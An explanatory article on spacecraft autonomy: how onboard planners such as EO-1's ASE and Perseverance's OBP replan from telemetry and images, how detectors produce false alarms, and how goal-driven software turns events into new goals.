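# Spacecraft that set goals and replan from live data: how they work, how operators override them, and how they fail

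## How spacecraft are commanded and what onboard replanning changes

For most of the history of spaceflight, people have operated uncrewed spacecraft with lists of timed commands. Engineers write the list on Earth, transmit it, and find out afterwards what happened. Since the late 1990s, a few missions have moved part of this work on board. In onboard replanning, the spacecraft's software reads telemetry (measurements of the spacecraft's own state, such as battery charge or motor temperature) and sometimes images, compares what has happened with what the plan assumed, and changes the plan. In some cases the software also adds tasks that no operator asked for.

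Much of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from two NASA missions. Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) was a satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. By 2004 it was running the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), software that looked for events such as eruptions and floods in the satellite's images and replanned its observations accordingly. On Mars, software called the On Board Planner (OBP) has scheduled the Perseverance rover's daily work since October 2023.

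### Timed command sequences

*Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes the traditional routine for a deep-space probe. A team first agrees on a mission plan, which divides the available time among competing investigations. Engineers turn the plan into a sequence, a time-ordered list of commands such as opening a valve or turning the main antenna towards Earth. They often run the sequence on a simulator to predict how the spacecraft will respond, and revise it if they dislike the result. Then they wait for a contact, a period in which the ground and the spacecraft can exchange data, and send up the whole sequence, typically dozens or hundreds of commands. A program on board releases each command at its scheduled time. The spacecraft later sends down telemetry, which the engineers compare with their predictions.

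The program that releases the commands has no information about their purpose, so it cannot choose alternatives when something breaks. Spacecraft also carry fault protection, separate software that detects dangerous conditions and responds to them. Sometimes it can fix the problem and return the spacecraft to work. Otherwise it aborts the sequence and puts the spacecraft into safe mode, in which the spacecraft stops its mission work, keeps itself powered and waits for instructions from the ground. Safe mode can last days or weeks, and the mission loses whatever it had scheduled for that time.

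Engineers developed this scheme much further for Cassini, the Saturn probe launched in 1997. If the main engine shut down during the burn to put Cassini into orbit, the flight software could switch to the backup engine, restart the same sequence and recalculate the remaining change in velocity, but it could not write a new sequence. The developers had to design both the sequence and the software around that one manoeuvre. Pell and colleagues point out that extending the approach to other phases or other spacecraft would have required much more design work.

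Perseverance also began its mission on timed sequences. For more than two years after the landing in February 2021, a ground team set the times of the rover's activities in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). An activity is a unit of work, such as a drive or a set of photographs, with a duration, resource needs and conditions for starting. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) describes the sequence format, which every earlier Mars rover had also used. A master sequence held the commands for one or more Martian days (sols). It switched the rover's computer on and off at fixed times and started sub-master sequences, which ran the activities and could start further sequences. The sequences fixed the order of activities, the rover's sleep periods and the heating of its motors and electronics. The format could not express that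 one activity depended on another or that two could run at once.

This causes trouble because nobody knows exactly how long a drive or a photograph will take. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team for Curiosity, an older Mars rover, dealt with this by grouping activities into blocks, such as science before the drive, the drive, and imaging after it. Each block included spare time in case its activities ran long, then a cleanup that ended anything still running before the next block began.

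Most of this padding went unused. Activities on Curiosity took on average 28% less time than predicted, according to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020). At that average, an activity predicted to take an hour finishes in about 43 minutes, and the rover then waits out the rest of the hour plus the padding. The figure comes from a case study of three campaigns, covering 67 sols, that the researchers chose for their emphasis on driving and remote imaging, so it may not hold for drilling and sampling. For the campaign at Pahrump Hills, Gaines and colleagues estimated that the rover had enough spare energy and computer time for another 72 hours of campaign work over 19 sols, or nearly four hours a sol.

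### Why the ground cannot react in time

Operators can't watch a Mars rover live and start each activity when the last one ends, because a radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to get there, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). At the longest delay, an operator sees the rover as it was 24 minutes ago, and any correction takes another 24 minutes to arrive.

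In practice, a cycle of data and commands takes much longer than the signal's travel time. Curiosity's team normally sends new commands in the Martian morning. Orbiting spacecraft relay the rover's data several times a sol, but only data that arrive before the team's next planning shift can influence the next plan, and the team mostly works daytime hours on Earth. When the rover's end-of-day data reach Earth late in the day, planning waits until the next morning, and the rover starts a new sol without new commands. If the rover drove on that sol, the team would be planning from pictures of a place it had already left, so the team limits what the rover may do. Gaines and colleagues report that 41% of Curiosity's sols were restricted in this way. They considered the dependence on people on the ground perhaps the largest drag on productivity they observed, larger than the padding.

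EO-1 flew at an altitude of 705 kilometres, where signal delay was negligible, but it had few contacts with the ground. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, reported eight ten-minute contacts a day, which left an average gap of nearly three hours. To follow up an eruption from the ground, somebody had to receive the image, notice the lava, write new commands and wait for another contact. Deep-space missions may have far fewer contacts, sometimes one every several weeks. Between contacts, a probe can broadcast telemetry at a low rate, but it has no confirmation that anyone has received it, so it generally cannot call for prompt help.

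Software that only reschedules activities can recover the idle minutes in a Curiosity plan. It helps much less on a restricted sol, when the rover has to wait for someone to look at the new pictures and pick a target. To remove that wait, operators would have to let the software choose targets as well as set the schedule.

### Four steps of delegation

The table shows four steps in how much a mission hands over to its software. In it, a "goal" specifies a result, such as an image of a given place, without the commands that achieve it. A constraint is a rule that every valid plan must obey, such as a minimum battery charge. The last column gives the nearest level in a European standard.

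| Step | What people supply | What the software decides | Example | European level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed sequence | Commands and their times | Nothing; it releases commands on time | Perseverance before October 2023 | E2 |
| Rescheduling of given activities | Activities, priorities and constraints | When each activity runs, and whether it still fits | Perseverance with OBP | Between E3 and E4 |
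| Planning from given goals | Goals and constraints | Which activities will achieve the goals, and when | Remote Agent, 1999 | E4 |
| Goal generation | Initial goals, and rules for adding others | Which further goals to pursue, and how | EO-1 with ASE | E4 |

OBP reschedules work that people chose. Operators send it a file of activities, with the time windows in which each may run and the constraints between them. For instance, the rover must drive to a new location before photographing it. If the drive ends early, OBP can start the next activity or let the rover sleep sooner. If the drive runs long, OBP delays or drops later activities. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 OBP had executed more than 12,000 activities that scientists and engineers had requested. OBP adds supporting work itself by deciding when to switch the computer on and off and when to heat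 the equipment an activity needs, but it does not add photographs of rocks that look interesting.

ASE could add goals. Operators gave it a list of places to watch, including Mount Etna, and onboard software checked each image the satellite took for fresh lava or an active vent. If the software found either, it issued a new goal to keep observing the volcano, and the planner made room for another image. People had chosen the volcano, built the detector and approved the rule that a detection should trigger another observation, but nobody had requested that particular observation. The satellite could schedule it before anyone on Earth had seen the image that prompted it.

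The two kinds of software therefore fail in different ways. If OBP works from a bad reading, it may run a wanted activity at a poor time or leave it out. A false detection could lead ASE to use power, data storage and a pass over the target for an unwanted image, possibly in place of a wanted one.

Some systems fall between the steps. Curiosity's engineers, for example, have delegated a single scheduling decision to the rover. They still pad their time estimates, but according to Mars Daily's *Marking 13 Years on Mars NASAs Curiosity Picks Up New Skills*, the rover now goes to sleep if it finishes early.

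The European standard, ECSS-E-ST-70-11, divides things up somewhat differently. Its current edition, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), defines four levels for carrying out routine operations:

- **E1:** the ground controls the spacecraft in real time, and commands stored on board serve only for safety.
- **E2:** the spacecraft carries out operations that people planned in advance, from a stored schedule.
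- **E3:** operations adapt to events, meaning things the onboard software concludes have happened. An event can trigger a command or start a stored procedure.
- **E4:** the spacecraft replans its mission around goals.

E1 involves less delegation than any of the four steps in the table. OBP fits E4 only loosely because it starts from activities, not goals, but it does compute a new schedule, whereas an E3 system could simply run a prewritten procedure. Planning from given goals is clearly E4. Goal generation must also be classed as E4 because the standard has no higher level, so the label doesn't show whether a spacecraft can add its own goals. Alongside its list of levels, the standard refers designers to detailed requirements for stored schedules, control procedures and event-triggered actions, but to none specifically for goal-oriented replanning, although its general rules for autonomous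 functions still apply.

Remote Agent, an experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, was the first onboard planner of this kind to fly. Its planner broke goals down into activities, ordered them to avoid conflicts and checked the result against the available resources. In October 1995, a prototype had handled a demanding ground simulation of Cassini's arrival at Saturn. Pell and colleagues report that it replanned around a wide variety of failures, including some unintended errors in the simulator, and still reached orbit within the time allowed. During the 1999 flight, a software deadlock interrupted the experiment.

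### Planner, executive and flight software

Replanning software usually has three layers, largely because some decisions must be made faster than others. On the EO-1 satellite, the top layer was a planner called CASPER, which chose activities and scheduled them within the satellite's constraints. Planning took tens of minutes. The middle layer, called the executive, turned planned activities into commands and monitored their execution. It used a commercial package, Spacecraft Command Language (SCL), and worked on a timescale of several seconds. The bottom layer was the satellite's ordinary flight software, which controlled the hardware, responded fastest and had independent fault protection.

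Given a new goal to photograph Etna, CASPER found a slot for the observation, SCL expanded it into detailed commands, and the flight software carried them out. SCL's commands entered the flight software at the same level as sequences from the ground, so the fault protection that guarded the satellite against operators' mistakes also guarded it against ASE's. Chien and colleagues built safety constraints into every layer where this was feasible, so a lower layer could catch a violation that the planner had missed.

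Perseverance's software is divided in much the same way. OBP has a planning task, which builds the schedule, and a plan controller, which does much of an executive's job by checking whether the rover is ready for each activity and shifting start times when it is not. The rest of the flight software works alongside and beneath them. Remote Agent also had a planner and an executive above the flight software, plus a component that inferred the hardware's most likely state from commands and sensor readings.

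EO-1 repeated its ground track every 16 days, and in that time it had at least ten opportunities to view a given place, half of them at night. A follow-up image might therefore have to wait a day or two, even if the software requested it immediately. ASE worked with images from Hyperion, an instrument that recorded 220 spectral bands, but the onboard software could analyse only 12 of them at a time. ASE ran on the processor that managed data storage, while the satellite's other processor ran the spacecraft.

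Perseverance's planner has to budget energy, time and heat, because the rover drains its battery while awake and must warm many of its parts before using them. The team switched from master sequences to the onboard planner (OBP) on 5 October 2023. They went back to master sequences from 8 November to 1 December, during solar conjunction, and then returned to OBP. During conjunction, the Sun lies between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact.

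Computing power was scarce on both. ASE could use about 4 million instructions per second of its processor's capacity. Perseverance's computer can execute 266 million per second, still far fewer than an ordinary laptop, and Parjan and Gaines note that OBP has to share that capacity with the rest of the rover's flight software.

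## How software turns telemetry and images into events

A planner needs events, such as "the heater has failed" or "the volcano is erupting", which detection software must derive from data such as voltages and photographs. The three main methods are checking a measurement against fixed limits, comparing a measurement with a prediction, and sorting the pixels of an image into classes. Any of these methods can miss an event, or report one that did not happen or was really something else. Making a detector more sensitive reduces misses but usually adds false reports.

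### Fixed limits

For a limit check, engineers choose the normal range of a measurement, such as 0 to 30°C for a battery's temperature. The software reads the sensor, converts the raw number into degrees and reports an event if the result is outside the range. This takes almost no computing power, and anyone can see afterwards why the event was reported. Many spacecraft monitoring systems still rely on such limits, as Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*.

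The same method can find scientific events. In *Enabling Onboard Detection of Events of Scientific Interest for the Europa Clipper*, Wagstaff, Doran and colleagues (2019) designed a check for hot spots on Jupiter's moon Europa. The software would convert each pixel of a thermal image to an approximate temperature and flag anything above 140 kelvin (−133°C). In 5,000 simulated observations, that limit was high enough to prevent false detections, but the check could find a 170-kelvin patch filling only about a fifth of a pixel. The simulation left out noise from Jupiter's radiation, so the check might do worse on the real instrument. Wagstaff and colleagues concluded that missions are most likely to adopt simple methods that people can interpret.

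A limit that is right for one hardware state can be wrong for another. The *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gives an example from ASE, a project JPL led. In July 2004, ASE's executive did not begin a planned transmission because the transceiver's voltage and current readings failed a limit check. The transceiver was off, and those readings are meaningful only when it is on. Operators started the transmission manually, and engineers removed the limit. Ground tests had not exposed the mistake because the simulator always supplied readings for a transceiver that was on.

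### Comparing a prediction with a reading

A reading can be within its limits and still reveal a fault. If a heater has been on for an hour and the motor beside it has not warmed up, the heater has probably failed, even though the motor's temperature may be safe. To detect this, the software needs a prediction of what the sensor should read.

It starts from an estimate of the spacecraft's current state, applies the commands sent since then and a model of the hardware, and predicts the next reading. It then subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. Engineers call the difference the residual. A large residual means that the spacecraft, the sensor or the model is not behaving as expected. The software also uses the residual to correct its estimate:

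new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the sensor's error. This calculation is the one-variable form of the Kalman filter, a standard method of state estimation. Suppose the software predicts a battery temperature of 20°C with a variance of 1, and a sensor with a variance of 4 reads 25°C. K is P/(P + R), or 0.2, so the new estimate is 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 21°C. The expected standard deviation of the residual is the square root of P + R, about 2.2°C. The residual of 5°C is a little over twice that, too small to trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations.

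The correction can also hide a fault. If a sensor drifts slowly, each update pulls the estimate slightly towards the false reading, and the residual may never grow large enough to trigger the alarm.

### Filtering, persistence and voting

Healthy sensors also cause false alarms. If a sensor's errors follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of residuals will exceed a threshold of three standard deviations by chance. At one reading a second, a single channel would produce about 233 false alarms a day.

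A persistence check raises an alarm only after several bad readings in a row. If it requires three, and the errors are independent, the 233 false alarms a day fall to about one every year and a half. However, the check delays each alarm by two readings, or two seconds here, and misses any real event shorter than three readings.

Filtering smooths the readings before the software checks them. Averaging the last ten readings cuts the random noise to about a third of that in a single reading. But after a sudden jump, the average takes five readings to get halfway to the new value and ten to reach it.

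Voting compares several sensors that measure the same thing. With three thermometers, the software can take the middle value, and one faulty thermometer cannot push that value outside the range of the other two. Voting adds almost no delay if the software reads the sensors together, but otherwise the software has to wait for the slowest sensor.

*An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy*, by Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues, describes a simulation of 50 normal orbits and three with extra friction in the reaction wheels, which spin to turn a satellite. A statistical detector that summarised recent stretches of data caught the friction every time. Its false alarms were isolated, whereas the real faults set off dense runs of alarms. This difference favours persistence checks, though the researchers found it only in simulated telemetry. A neural network that looked for odd combinations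 of readings missed the friction, which the researchers attribute to the fault showing up as a pattern over time.

None of these checks catches an error that affects every reading in the same way. A jammed sensor passes a persistence check, and a majority vote can accept a wrong temperature from three thermometers that share a faulty power supply. ASE had a simpler weakness in April 2004, when it relied on a single record. It had extracted the bands it needed from an image, but a bug in the flight software's timing code made the completion check time out. The record therefore showed a failure, and the image analysis never ran. JPL suggested checking several records instead of one, which would help only if they did not all depend on the faulty timing code.

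### Learned detectors on real telemetry

Modelling every component takes a lot of work, so researchers also train neural networks to predict telemetry from past data. The European Space Agency has published a benchmark for this, with real telemetry from two of its missions. It has 176 channels and 844 labelled events, 148 of them anomalies.

In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) tested anomaly detectors on six channels from the first mission. Their best detector learned to forecast normal telemetry and raised an alarm when readings strayed too far from the forecast. They compared it with a network that labelled stretches of telemetry directly as normal or anomalous. Nguyen and colleagues tested five other methods on both missions. The table gives selected results.

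| Detector | Study | Telemetry | Alarms that were false | Anomalies missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast and threshold | Goetze and colleagues | Mission 1, six channels | 0.2% | 27.7% |
| The same, shrunk for onboard use | Goetze and colleagues | Mission 1, six channels | 0.1% | 38.4% |
| Direct labelling | Goetze and colleagues | Mission 1, six channels | 4.7% | 63.1% |
| Statistical outlier detection | Nguyen and colleagues | Mission 1, six channels | 39.8% | 75.0% |
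| Neural network that learns links between channels | Nguyen and colleagues | Mission 1, all channels | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Neural network that looks for patterns of several lengths | Nguyen and colleagues | Mission 2, all channels | 75.7% | 31.3% |

The forecasting detector almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed more than a quarter of the anomalies. Shrinking it cut its estimated memory use from 2,043 to 59 kilobytes, small enough for a very modest satellite computer, but the smaller version missed more than a third of them. On all the channels of Mission 2, three out of four alarms from the best method Nguyen and colleagues tried were false.

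Their neural-network figures need some caution. Accuracy as they define it cannot exceed the share of alarms that are right, yet they report 73% accuracy for Mission 2, where only 24% of alarms were right. The figures may also count individual samples instead of whole events, so they are not strictly comparable with those of Goetze and colleagues.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) explains that the benchmark's score marks down detectors that flag a lot of normal data, because a detector that left its alarm on permanently would overlap every anomaly and produce no separate false alarms. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) says that an alarm counts as correct if it overlaps a real anomaly on any channel. A detector can therefore score well without identifying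 what has gone wrong.

### Finding the faulty component

Software must identify a failed component before a planner can work around the failure. Remote Agent, the experiment on Deep Space 1, used a program called Livingstone for this. Engineers gave Livingstone a model of each component that listed its possible states, the readings each state should produce and the rough probability of each failure. A valve, for example, could be open, closed or stuck closed. Livingstone tracked the commands and predicted the sensor readings. When the actual readings differed, it searched for the most probable combination of component states that would explain them all.

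Suppose a spacecraft opens a fuel valve, but the flow sensor shows no flow. If the valve sticks once in 1,000 uses and the sensor fails once in 200, a failed sensor is five times as likely as a stuck valve. Now an accelerometer, which also fails once in 200 uses, shows no thrust. A stuck valve would explain both readings. Two separate sensor failures would too, but the chance of both is 1 in 40,000, so a stuck valve is now 40 times as likely.

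That conclusion depends on the sensors failing independently. If both draw power from the same supply, one electrical fault could disable both, and Livingstone could diagnose that fault only if its model included the supply. Livingstone also used coarse values such as "flow" and "no flow", which other software derived from the raw readings, so a badly chosen threshold in that software could also cause a wrong diagnosis.

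A later version, Livingstone 2, was uploaded to EO-1 in September 2004 to diagnose hardware faults, which ASE's developers had not made a priority because such faults are rare. It was still flying with ASE in August 2005.

### ASE's image detectors

ASE looked for scientific events in images from Hyperion. It could read 12 spectral bands at a time and normally used six of them to detect cloud, as Sherwood, Chien and colleagues explain in *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*. The other six depended on what it was looking for.

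ASE also calibrated its images only partly, because the processor was too slow for full calibration. According to Castano, Mazzoni and colleagues (2005), in *Learning Classifiers for Science Event Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*, ASE corrected each image using a dark image taken within a few minutes of it, but skipped the corrections for smear and echo in the short-wave infrared, so values there came out too high. Using ratios between bands helped somewhat, because a ratio does not change if both bands read 10% high, though an error in only one band still distorts it. When the team built its ice classifier by hand, it therefore used images it had processed on the ground in the same incomplete way.

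**Volcanoes.** The volcano detector looked for surfaces hotter than about 400 kelvin (127°C). Reflected sunlight generally weakens towards longer infrared wavelengths, while the glow of a hot surface usually strengthens. Chien, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Onboard Science Product Generation on the Earth Observing One Mission and Beyond*, give the rules for labelling a pixel "hot":

- The signals at 1.65, 2.25 and 2.28 micrometres must all lie between 0.625 and 750, which excludes dim and noisy pixels.
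- The slope G = (signal at 2.28 − signal at 1.65) / (2.28 − 1.65) must exceed 0.13558.
- The average of the signals at 1.65 and 2.28 must be less than 1.2 times the signal at 2.25, which excludes an isolated spike at 2.28.

Very hot lava glows more strongly at shorter wavelengths, so it can fail the slope test. A second set of rules, for "extreme" pixels, therefore requires only that the signal at 2.28 micrometres be more than half the signal at 1.65 micrometres. These rules also check the brightness at 1.25 micrometres instead of 2.25 micrometres.

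ASE counted the hot pixels and compared the total with the count from an earlier image of the same place. Volcanic activity typically covered 5 to 30 of the 262,144 pixels in an image, according to the 2005 paper by Chien and colleagues. A detector that wrongly flagged one pixel in 10,000 would produce about 26 false hot pixels, as many as a real eruption might.

The cloud detector applied thresholds to its six bands. ASE could discard an image that was more than half cloud, and could also use the detector to interpret a negative result. *Maximizing Mission Science Return Through Use of Spacecraft Autonomy*, by Davies, Chien and colleagues, describes running it after a daytime image of a volcano showed no heat, to check whether cloud might have hidden the activity.

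**Floods.** Water reflects some green light but absorbs most near-infrared light. One flood detector therefore divided the signal at 0.55 micrometres by the signal at 0.86, and a second used 0.99 and 0.86. The team developed the pair to cope with different amounts of sediment in the water. ASE then compared the numbers of water and land pixels with those in an earlier image. In ground tests on existing Hyperion images, Sherwood and colleagues found that cloud or heavy smoke could make the flood detector fail. ASE screened images for cloud before looking for floods, but this screen would not necessarily remove smoke.

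**Ice.** Snow is bright in visible light and dark in the short-wave infrared. ASE's hand-built ice classifier used this contrast, in the form of an index:

(signal at 0.56 − signal at 1.65) / (signal at 0.56 + signal at 1.65)

A series of 20 steps then sorted pixels into snow, water, ice and land. Castano and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a program that learns the boundaries between classes from labelled examples. It calculated a weighted sum of 11 bands for each of five classes, including cloud. If any band was missing, the program left the pixel unclassified.

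On 50 test images containing about 91 million pixels, the hand-built classifier labelled 83% of the pixels correctly and the learned one 81%. Land raised both averages considerably, because it was easy to recognise and made up 59% of the pixels. Ice made up only 2%. When the learned classifier labelled a pixel as ice, it was right 40% of the time, and it found 48% of the real ice. The corresponding figures for the hand-built classifier were 53% and 50%.

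ASE detected change from the proportion of pixels in each class. It could not compare two images pixel by pixel, because a timing error of one second shifted a scene by about 7 kilometres, or 230 pixels. It reported that sea ice was breaking up only if cloud and unclassified pixels made up less than 60% of the image, and snow and ice made up less than 86% of the snow, ice and water combined. On 1 December 2004, the learned classifier correctly found open water near South Georgia, and ASE scheduled another image.

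EO-1's processor took about 5 minutes to find volcanic heat, 5 to 10 for cloud, 30 to 40 for floods, and 40 to 50 for snow and ice.

### How rare events produce false triggers

Both classifiers were least reliable on ice, the rarest class. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that an event is present in 1% of scenes and that a detector is right 95% of the time, both on scenes with the event and on scenes without it. In 10,000 scenes:

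- 100 contain the event, and the detector finds 95 of them.
- 9,900 do not, and the detector wrongly reports an event in 495 of them.

That makes 590 triggers, of which 95 are true. A trigger is therefore true with a probability of only 16%.

If the software also requires a trigger from a second, independent detector of the same quality, that detector will confirm 95% of the 95 true triggers (about 90) and only 5% of the 495 false ones (about 25). A double trigger therefore has a 78% probability of being true, but the software now misses about 10% of the events instead of 5%.

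The improvement depends on the second detector making different mistakes. If both detectors use the same faulty sensor and make the same errors because of it, the second repeats all 495 false triggers and the probability stays at 16%. Partial overlap is nearly as harmful. If smoke causes half of the false triggers and always sets off both detectors, about 248 false triggers pass the second check because of smoke, along with a handful of others, and the probability rises to only 26%.

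Running two of ASE's classifiers on the same Hyperion image gives less protection against error than two independent detectors would, because the classifiers share the instrument, the incomplete calibration and any smoke in the air. A later image may be free of the smoke, but it comes from the same instrument. EO-1 also carried the Advanced Land Imager, a camera that could have supplied more independent evidence, but ASE could not access its data on board.

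Serious spacecraft faults are also rare. Goetze and colleagues cite a study of seven spacecraft that found fewer than 200 critical anomalies in more than a decade, or under three per spacecraft per year. A detector that checks telemetry every second would need an extremely low false alarm rate for most of its alarms to be real. How much false alarms matter depends on the response they trigger. A 16% chance of being right may well justify taking another photograph of a volcano, but it would be a poor reason to shut down a lander's engines. A false touchdown signal probably caused NASA's Mars Polar Lander to shut down its engines in 1999.

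## How an event becomes a new goal

Before a detected event can change a spacecraft's plan, software has to turn a detection such as "hot pixels at Mount Etna" into a request the planner can use, such as "photograph Mount Etna again within two days". It can apply rules that engineers wrote before the flight, or it can first try to identify the cause of an unexpected event. Either way, the new goal then competes with the spacecraft's existing goals.

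### Rules written in advance

The simplest method is a table of rules, each linking a type of event to a goal with a priority and a deadline. A rule for volcanoes might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- **Event:** at least ten hot pixels in an image of a listed volcano
- **Goal:** another image of the same volcano
- **Priority:** 2, on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 3
- **Deadline:** 48 hours after the first image

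When the detector reports the event, the software fills in the volcano's location and the time, then passes the goal to the planner. The goal's priority determines which other goals it can displace. Its deadline stops the software from trying to image an eruption that is long over, but the deadline has to allow for the time between passes. EO-1 had gaps of a day or two between passes, so a six-hour deadline would have ruled out many follow-up images.

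Engineers can read the whole table before launch and test every rule in it, so they know what kinds of goal the software can add. But the table covers only the situations they thought of. Aha (2018) notes in *Goal Reasoning* that if engineers could specify the right goal for every situation the software might meet, the software could simply look up its goal. A short table is enough for a satellite that watches for three or four kinds of event, but nobody could write a complete one for a probe exploring a moon that no spacecraft has visited.

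A rule also responds to a detection without checking its cause, so the one above would respond the same way to lava, a forest fire or a noisy sensor.

### ASE's volcano loop

ASE worked in this way. Its loop for a volcano such as Etna, as Chien and colleagues describe it, had seven steps:

1. CASPER scheduled an image of Etna, which was on the operators' list.
2. Hyperion recorded a strip 7.7 km wide and more than 50 km long.
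3. The software copied the 12 bands it could analyse, for about 30 km of the strip, into working memory.
4. The volcano detector analysed this portion and gave it a score.
5. If the detector had found activity, ASE added its follow-up goal. If it had found nothing, ASE did not send the image to Earth.
6. CASPER scheduled another image, and the executive carried out the new plan.
7. ASE analysed the new image in the same way, so the loop could continue for as long as the detector kept finding heat.

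Because of the fifth step, people on the ground were less likely to notice a missed eruption than a false detection. They could look at the image from a false detection and see that nothing had erupted, but the image of a missed eruption stayed on board, where ASE could delete it to save space.

ASE also used the detector's score to decide how much to transmit. An eruption usually covered so few pixels that sending only those pixels, in a few important bands, cut the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

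If the flood detector found significant flooding, ASE could give CASPER the goal of imaging neighbouring areas on later orbits to find out how far the water had spread. The software then selected a new place to photograph, whereas the volcano loop only returned to places on the operators' list.

### Goal-driven autonomy

In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced a method in which a program explains an event before setting a new goal. They built the method into ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) and tested it in a US Navy training simulator.

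The method begins with a planner that receives a model of the world, the current state and a goal. The planner produces a list of actions, a₁ to aₙ, and a matching list of expectations, x₁ to xₙ, which describe how things should stand after each action. While the plan runs, the software goes through four steps:

1. **Notice a discrepancy.** After action aᵢ, it compares what it observes with xᵢ. Any difference is a discrepancy, d.
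2. **Explain it.** It forms a hypothesis, e, about what caused d.
3. **Formulate a goal.** From d, e and the current state, it produces a new goal, g.
4. **Manage the goals.** It adds g to the goals already waiting, changes or drops others if necessary, and chooses which goal the planner should work on next.

*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) gives the example of a ship carrying cargo when signs of a storm appear. The software adds the goal of getting the ship to shelter and puts it ahead of delivering the cargo. Once the storm has passed, the software should return to the delivery.

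ARTUE performed well in the Navy simulator, and Molineaux and colleagues found that each component contributed to the result. But a simulated sea is much easier to observe and repeat than a real spacecraft fault, so this is only weak evidence about how well the method would explain a real fault.

Some discrepancies do not need a new goal. *Toward Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues) distinguishes an anomaly, where the observed state differs from the expected one, from a problem, which is an anomaly that requires a response. A battery at 79% when the plan predicted 80% is an anomaly, but probably not a problem.

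Later work describes the fourth step in more detail. In what Aha calls the Goal Lifecycle, the software formulates a goal, selects it to pursue, generates several ways to achieve it, commits to one and carries it out. If something goes wrong, the software can repair the plan, or it can postpone, replace or drop the goal. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) explores whether one planning method, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones, can handle all these stages.

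*Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a single spacecraft form hypotheses about an unfamiliar world and test them itself. A probe takes about ten years to reach Saturn's moons, so a series of missions, each designed around the last one's discoveries, would take centuries. The single spacecraft's software would have to generate scientific goals that nobody had anticipated before launch.

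### How a wrong explanation produces a wrong goal

Suppose a plan predicts that a satellite's battery will be 80% charged after an hour in sunlight, but the sensor reads 65%. The battery is fine, but the sensor is reading low. The table shows what would follow from each of three possible explanations.

| Explanation | New goal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The solar panel is not facing the Sun | Turn the satellite until it is | The satellite loses observing time, and the reading stays low |
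| An instrument is using too much power | Switch the instrument off | The satellite loses the instrument's data, and the reading stays low |
| The sensor is reading low | Compare the reading with the battery's voltage | The software finds the faulty sensor |

Each of the three goals specifies a result the satellite can achieve, and a planner could find a safe way to achieve it. A planner checks whether a goal fits the satellite's constraints, but it cannot check whether the explanation behind the goal is true.

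If the software turns the satellite and the charge reading does not rise as predicted, it has a new discrepancy and can look for a better explanation. But if the sensor happens to recover during the turn, the wrong explanation will appear to be right. Aha describes systems that learn from their explanations and use them to interpret similar events later. Such a system could keep turning the satellite every time the sensor failed.

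The rules that connect an explanation to a goal can also be wrong. Powell and colleagues studied this with T-ARTUE, a version of ARTUE that learned its rules by questioning an expert, simulated by a program that always had the right answer. In one example, T-ARTUE could learn to seek shelter based partly on a helicopter's position, when only the signs of a storm should have mattered. In another, the ship continued to its destination even though a nearby vessel had asked for help.

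With regular corrections, T-ARTUE reached 90% of the best possible performance after 5 practice runs in one scenario and 15 in the other. Without any corrections, it sometimes performed disastrously, because it could make a wrong assumption early on that its own questions never exposed. A spacecraft out of contact for weeks would have nobody to correct it.

### Choosing among too many goals

Scientists usually ask for more observations than a spacecraft has the time, power or storage to make, and onboard detections add to the list. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* explains that many planners treat the whole list as a single goal and report failure unless they can achieve all of it. Other software therefore has to choose a set of goals that the spacecraft can manage.

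*Providing Goal-Based Autonomy for Commanding a Spacecraft* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2008) describes a program that Gregg Rabideau, Steve Chien and Ning Liu wrote for JPL to turn events into new goals. In the early version, each goal has a fixed start time and duration, and a lower-priority goal cannot displace a higher-priority one.

*Tractable Goal Selection with Oversubscribed Resources* (Rabideau, Chien and McLaren, 2009) describes one version of the method in full. Each goal has a priority, a start and end time, and a list of the resources it needs. When a goal arrives, the software removes every selected goal of the same or lower priority from the plan, except those that have already started. It then goes through the goals at those priorities, highest first, and adds each one that does not conflict with the goals already selected. It considers goals of equal priority in the order they were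 requested.

Take three observations, where 3 is the highest priority:

- C has priority 3.
- B has priority 2 and overlaps with C.
- A has priority 1 and overlaps with B, but not with C.

The software selects C and rejects B. Rejecting B allows it to select A, even though A has the lowest priority. It also stores B. If operators later cancel C, the software puts B in the plan in place of C and removes A.

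When a spacecraft's software detects an event, it can add a new goal or change an existing one. If it detects a volcanic eruption, for example, it can raise the priority of images that scientists have already requested.

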